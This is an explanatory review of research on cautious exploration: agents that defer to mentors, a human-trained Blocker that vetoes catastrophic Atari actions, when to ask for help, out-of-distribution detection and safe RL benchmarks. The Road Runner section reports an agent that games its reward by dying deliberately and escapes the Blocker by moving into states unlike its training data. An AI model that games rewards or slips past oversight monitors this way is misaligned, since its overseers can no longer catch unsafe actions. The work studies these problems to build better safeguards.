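An agent can judge unfamiliarity by its own uncertainty instead of measuring distances. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with a universal Bayesian prior that returns control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that pursuing reward seems risky. Its regret relative to the best of its mentors is sublinear. It also has a safety guarantee similar to that of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent: when acting by itself, it does not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter proved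 that their agent eventually matches its mentor but gave no rate, so the regret bound is an advance. However, the computational problem gets worse, because nobody can compute a universal prior exactly. Finding computable approximations and preventing the agent from creating unsafe successors remain future work.

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor and let the learner learn from its own rewards, including bad ones. In their model, the learner either abstains or commits to an existing policy, and some caution is essential. For example, suppose that for any distance u above 1, the fraction of situations farther than u from the familiar one is 1/u. Half of all situations are more than 2 units away, one in a thousand is more than 1,000 units away, and the average distance is infinite. If losses grow in proportion to distance, a learner that always commits on the first round has an infinite expected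 loss.

The algorithm therefore commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its experience hasn't shown that committing is harmful. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the region has a radius of 10, no single commitment can lose more than 10 units of reward. If the algorithm commits in one situation and gets a reward of −4, then, ignoring noise, committing is also harmful in every situation less than 4 units away. The trusted region is larger for longer horizons, because larger losses can be averaged over more steps while regret per step still goes to zero.

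Liaw and Plaut prove sublinear regret when situations come independently from a fixed distribution. In this model, the learner's actions can't lead it into a trap because they don't affect which situation comes next. The method also requires that abstaining is always safe, and its regret bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

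## What happens when trained agents are made to explore cautiously or ask for help?

The proofs apply to learners that have exact distances, a suitable class of policies or a prior that contains the truth. Neural network agents usually have none of these, so only experiments can show how well caution and asking for help work in practice.

### A person who blocks catastrophes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues let a person veto an agent's actions in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, the person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it to block catastrophic actions during another 12 to 24 hours of training at full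 speed.

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

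For Pong, the person judged about 20,000 observations, of which 120 were catastrophes. The resulting Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent has more ways to die and can gain from dying. Dying at the right moment lets it repeat the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

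In the experiment, a mentor's judgements carried over to situations the mentor had not seen when the danger was simple, but not when it was varied. The Blocker had to classify every action as safe or catastrophic and could not refer unfamiliar cases back to the person, so the experiment does not test the familiarity check that Plaut and colleagues rely on. Saunders and colleagues suggest adding such a check, but warn that it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. They also chose only dangers that the overseer could avert at the last moment. To keep a car from sliding into a wall, an overseer would have to intervene much earlier.

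### Agents that forget what is dangerous

After the period of human oversight, another group of agents received large penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker to prevent them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but they never stopped causing them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action that the Blocker prevented.

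| How the agent chooses actions | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Most of the attempts at catastrophic actions happened because the agent kept learning. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying, from one in a billion to 0.3. The network had seen few recent examples of the danger and partly forgot it. The barrier function of Castellano and colleagues assumes no such forgetting, since it rules out an unsafe action permanently. An agent that uses a neural network may have to store that knowledge outside the part that keeps learning, as this one did with the Blocker.

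### How much human time would harder tasks take?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a human had to oversee the agent for about 4.4 hours: 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes. Oversight was this short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, "Trial without Error" estimates that oversight would take at least a year.

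A person who only answers the agent's questions has much less to do than one who watches every step. At 0.8 seconds each, 32,000 answers take about seven hours, while watching all million steps of the same run takes nine days. The figure of 32,000 comes from the one-dimensional example for Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, and that calculation leaves out constants. The time saved depends on the agent asking at the right moments.

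Many later systems still leave that decision to a person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews methods that combine reinforcement learning with human takeovers and finds that the operator generally has to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. Its own method trains a second agent to do all three and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

Theorists also assume that the mentor answers whenever the learner asks. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) objects that a robot left running unattended for a week has no expert on hand when conditions change. It proposes a group of networks that retrain themselves on the action they jointly favour. In simulated control tasks with a shifted, failed or increasingly noisy sensor, the networks could recover without an expert, but only if random parts of the input had been hidden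 from each of them. These experiments test whether an agent can adapt using what it already knows. The method doesn't replace a mentor when all the networks share the same mistake, because their joint choice then contains no new information about what is safe.

### When should an agent ask?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin was elsewhere, and the agent ran past it. A second agent, trained under the test conditions, acted as the mentor and supplied an action on request.

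The researchers compared several signals for asking over 1,000 generated levels:

- Five signals measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, for example by the probability of its preferred action.
- Two used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map training observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. One version received the raw image, the other the agent's internal representation of it.
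- A control rule asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step.

The researchers varied each signal's threshold and compared rewards at equal rates of asking. Every signal improved on never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. The five uncertainty signals performed about equally well, but they usually led the agent to ask only after it had reached the right-hand wall and missed the coin. Deep SVDD barely beat the uncertainty signals with raw images but did better with the internal representation. Asking at random clearly beat the uncertainty signals and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

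Asking for help at random works in CoinRun because help is useful at almost any point before the agent reaches the coin. It would be a poor safeguard against a single fatal step. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps, and would choose wrongly at the fatal step without help, dies nine times out of ten. Plaut and colleagues therefore combine random queries with a familiarity check.

Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules on the test levels, with access to the mentor, to see how much better an agent could do. Such training would be impossible in most real applications. With either rule, the agent earned far more than with any of the practical ones, and more than the mentor did alone. With the rule based on the raw image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the rule based only on the agent's internal representation,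 it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, because training had produced a rule that triggered requests near ledges, where the coin often lay.

The likely explanation is that the agent's representation does not include the coin, which it never needed to notice during training. Distances measured in such a representation can't satisfy local generalization. The same problem arises with a siren that a car's sensors can't detect, except that here the agent receives the information but fails to represent it.

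### Asking in 19 environments

A result from one game might not hold elsewhere, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent can hand control to an expert at any step and later take it back, but it has no interaction with the expert during training. Its score is the total reward minus a penalty for each step on which the expert acts. At the largest penalty, which equals the expert's average reward per step, an agent that always asks for help scores about zero.

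An agent that has never worked with the expert can't easily choose a threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues set the threshold through a rehearsal on the training tasks, where the agent plays the expert and a less trained copy plays the agent. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Tuning them under the true test conditions instead brought little further improvement in most environments. However, the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't make the rehearsal resemble the test closely enough, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those.

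No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, did surprisingly well. Signals based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun in the earlier study. Results from one environment therefore only weakly predict which signal will work in another.

The gap to the best possible rule remained large. Scores rose substantially in ten environments when the candidate rules came from neural networks trained on the test tasks with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple for deciding when to ask for help. The networks also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they received raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals, which fits the finding about the missing coin.

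Both studies test whether practical signals identify when an agent needs its mentor. The agents don't learn from the mentor's answers, so the studies don't test the central claim of the mentor theorems, that an agent can ask for help less and less often while staying safe. The mentors are also programs, which don't get tired, and an agent that makes a mistake loses at most the reward of one episode.

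### How well can detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The mentor guarantees depend on a nearly perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and tests on images give an idea of how far real detectors fall short. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for OpenMax, an older baseline method, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, OpenMax has an 89% chance of ranking a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. At 95% recall, its false-positive rate is 23% for handwritten digits but 48% for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. Newer methods may do better, but unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are the hardest to detect.

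Local generalization concerns how much risk a difference adds, so detecting that something is unfamiliar isn't enough to satisfy it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well on CIFAR-10 but gave very similar scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image. An agent can't use such a score to distinguish a harmless change from a deadly one.

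Another approach is to predict directly how well a model will perform on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten prediction methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for all complex real-world changes. This approach comes closer to testing local generalization, but the methods predict average performance on a whole data set, while an agent needs to know the risk of its next action.

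The proofs assume that the learner recognises an unfamiliar state before it acts, so an alarm a few steps later would not protect it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime were easy to detect. A measure of how common the current state was in normal operation worked best for detecting a stuck actuator. The PEDM detector did best on changes in the craft's dynamics, but with a trade-off in how quickly it reacted.

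### How many violations happen during training?

Testing only the final policy can miss unsafe behavior during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents with a limit on expected cost, therefore also measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. On the Humanoid Velocity task, every method satisfied the limit at the end, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. The algorithm P3O had the highest average learning efficiency over eight tasks, but also the largest overshoot on seven of them. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was more than 100% of the limit.

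Simpler tasks show the same pattern. In *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), an agent that had to balance a pole often broke the safety limits at first but consistently chose safe actions by episode 150. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees a lower bound on the probability of safety, but its agents also violate the constraints during training, mostly early on. According to the paper, stricter safety requirements lead to more violations during exploration, which is consistent with the theoretical bounds that worsen as the slack shrinks.

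These experiments test whether an agent can learn to respect a limit that it breaks at first. They don't test whether an agent can avoid all violations from the first episode, and neither does the version of ActSafe that collects its first data without a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

Agents that start from a known-safe region can do much better. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compared a new method with an earlier one, SNO-MDP, in simulations of a rover on terrain data from Mars.

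| | New method | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Violations afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| States certified safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Total computing time | 36 seconds | 87 seconds |

The new method had no violations and found a larger safe region than the earlier method, which had one. Avoiding violations therefore did not require a safe region as small as the earlier method's. The experiment tests whether a learner can expand a safe region efficiently on realistic terrain, but not what happens if the map of the terrain is wrong or the wheels slip. The difference in violations also comes from a single comparison, although one violation might have ended a real rover's mission.

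### Can training start again after a mistake?

All these safe-exploration results come from simulations, which can restart after a failure, whereas a system that learns among people can't undo the harm it causes. Saunders and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated thousands of offensive tweets. People had already read some of them by the time the company took it down. Practising in a simulator first would avoid some of these mistakes, but Saunders and colleagues think that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, particularly how people change their strategy in response to the machine.
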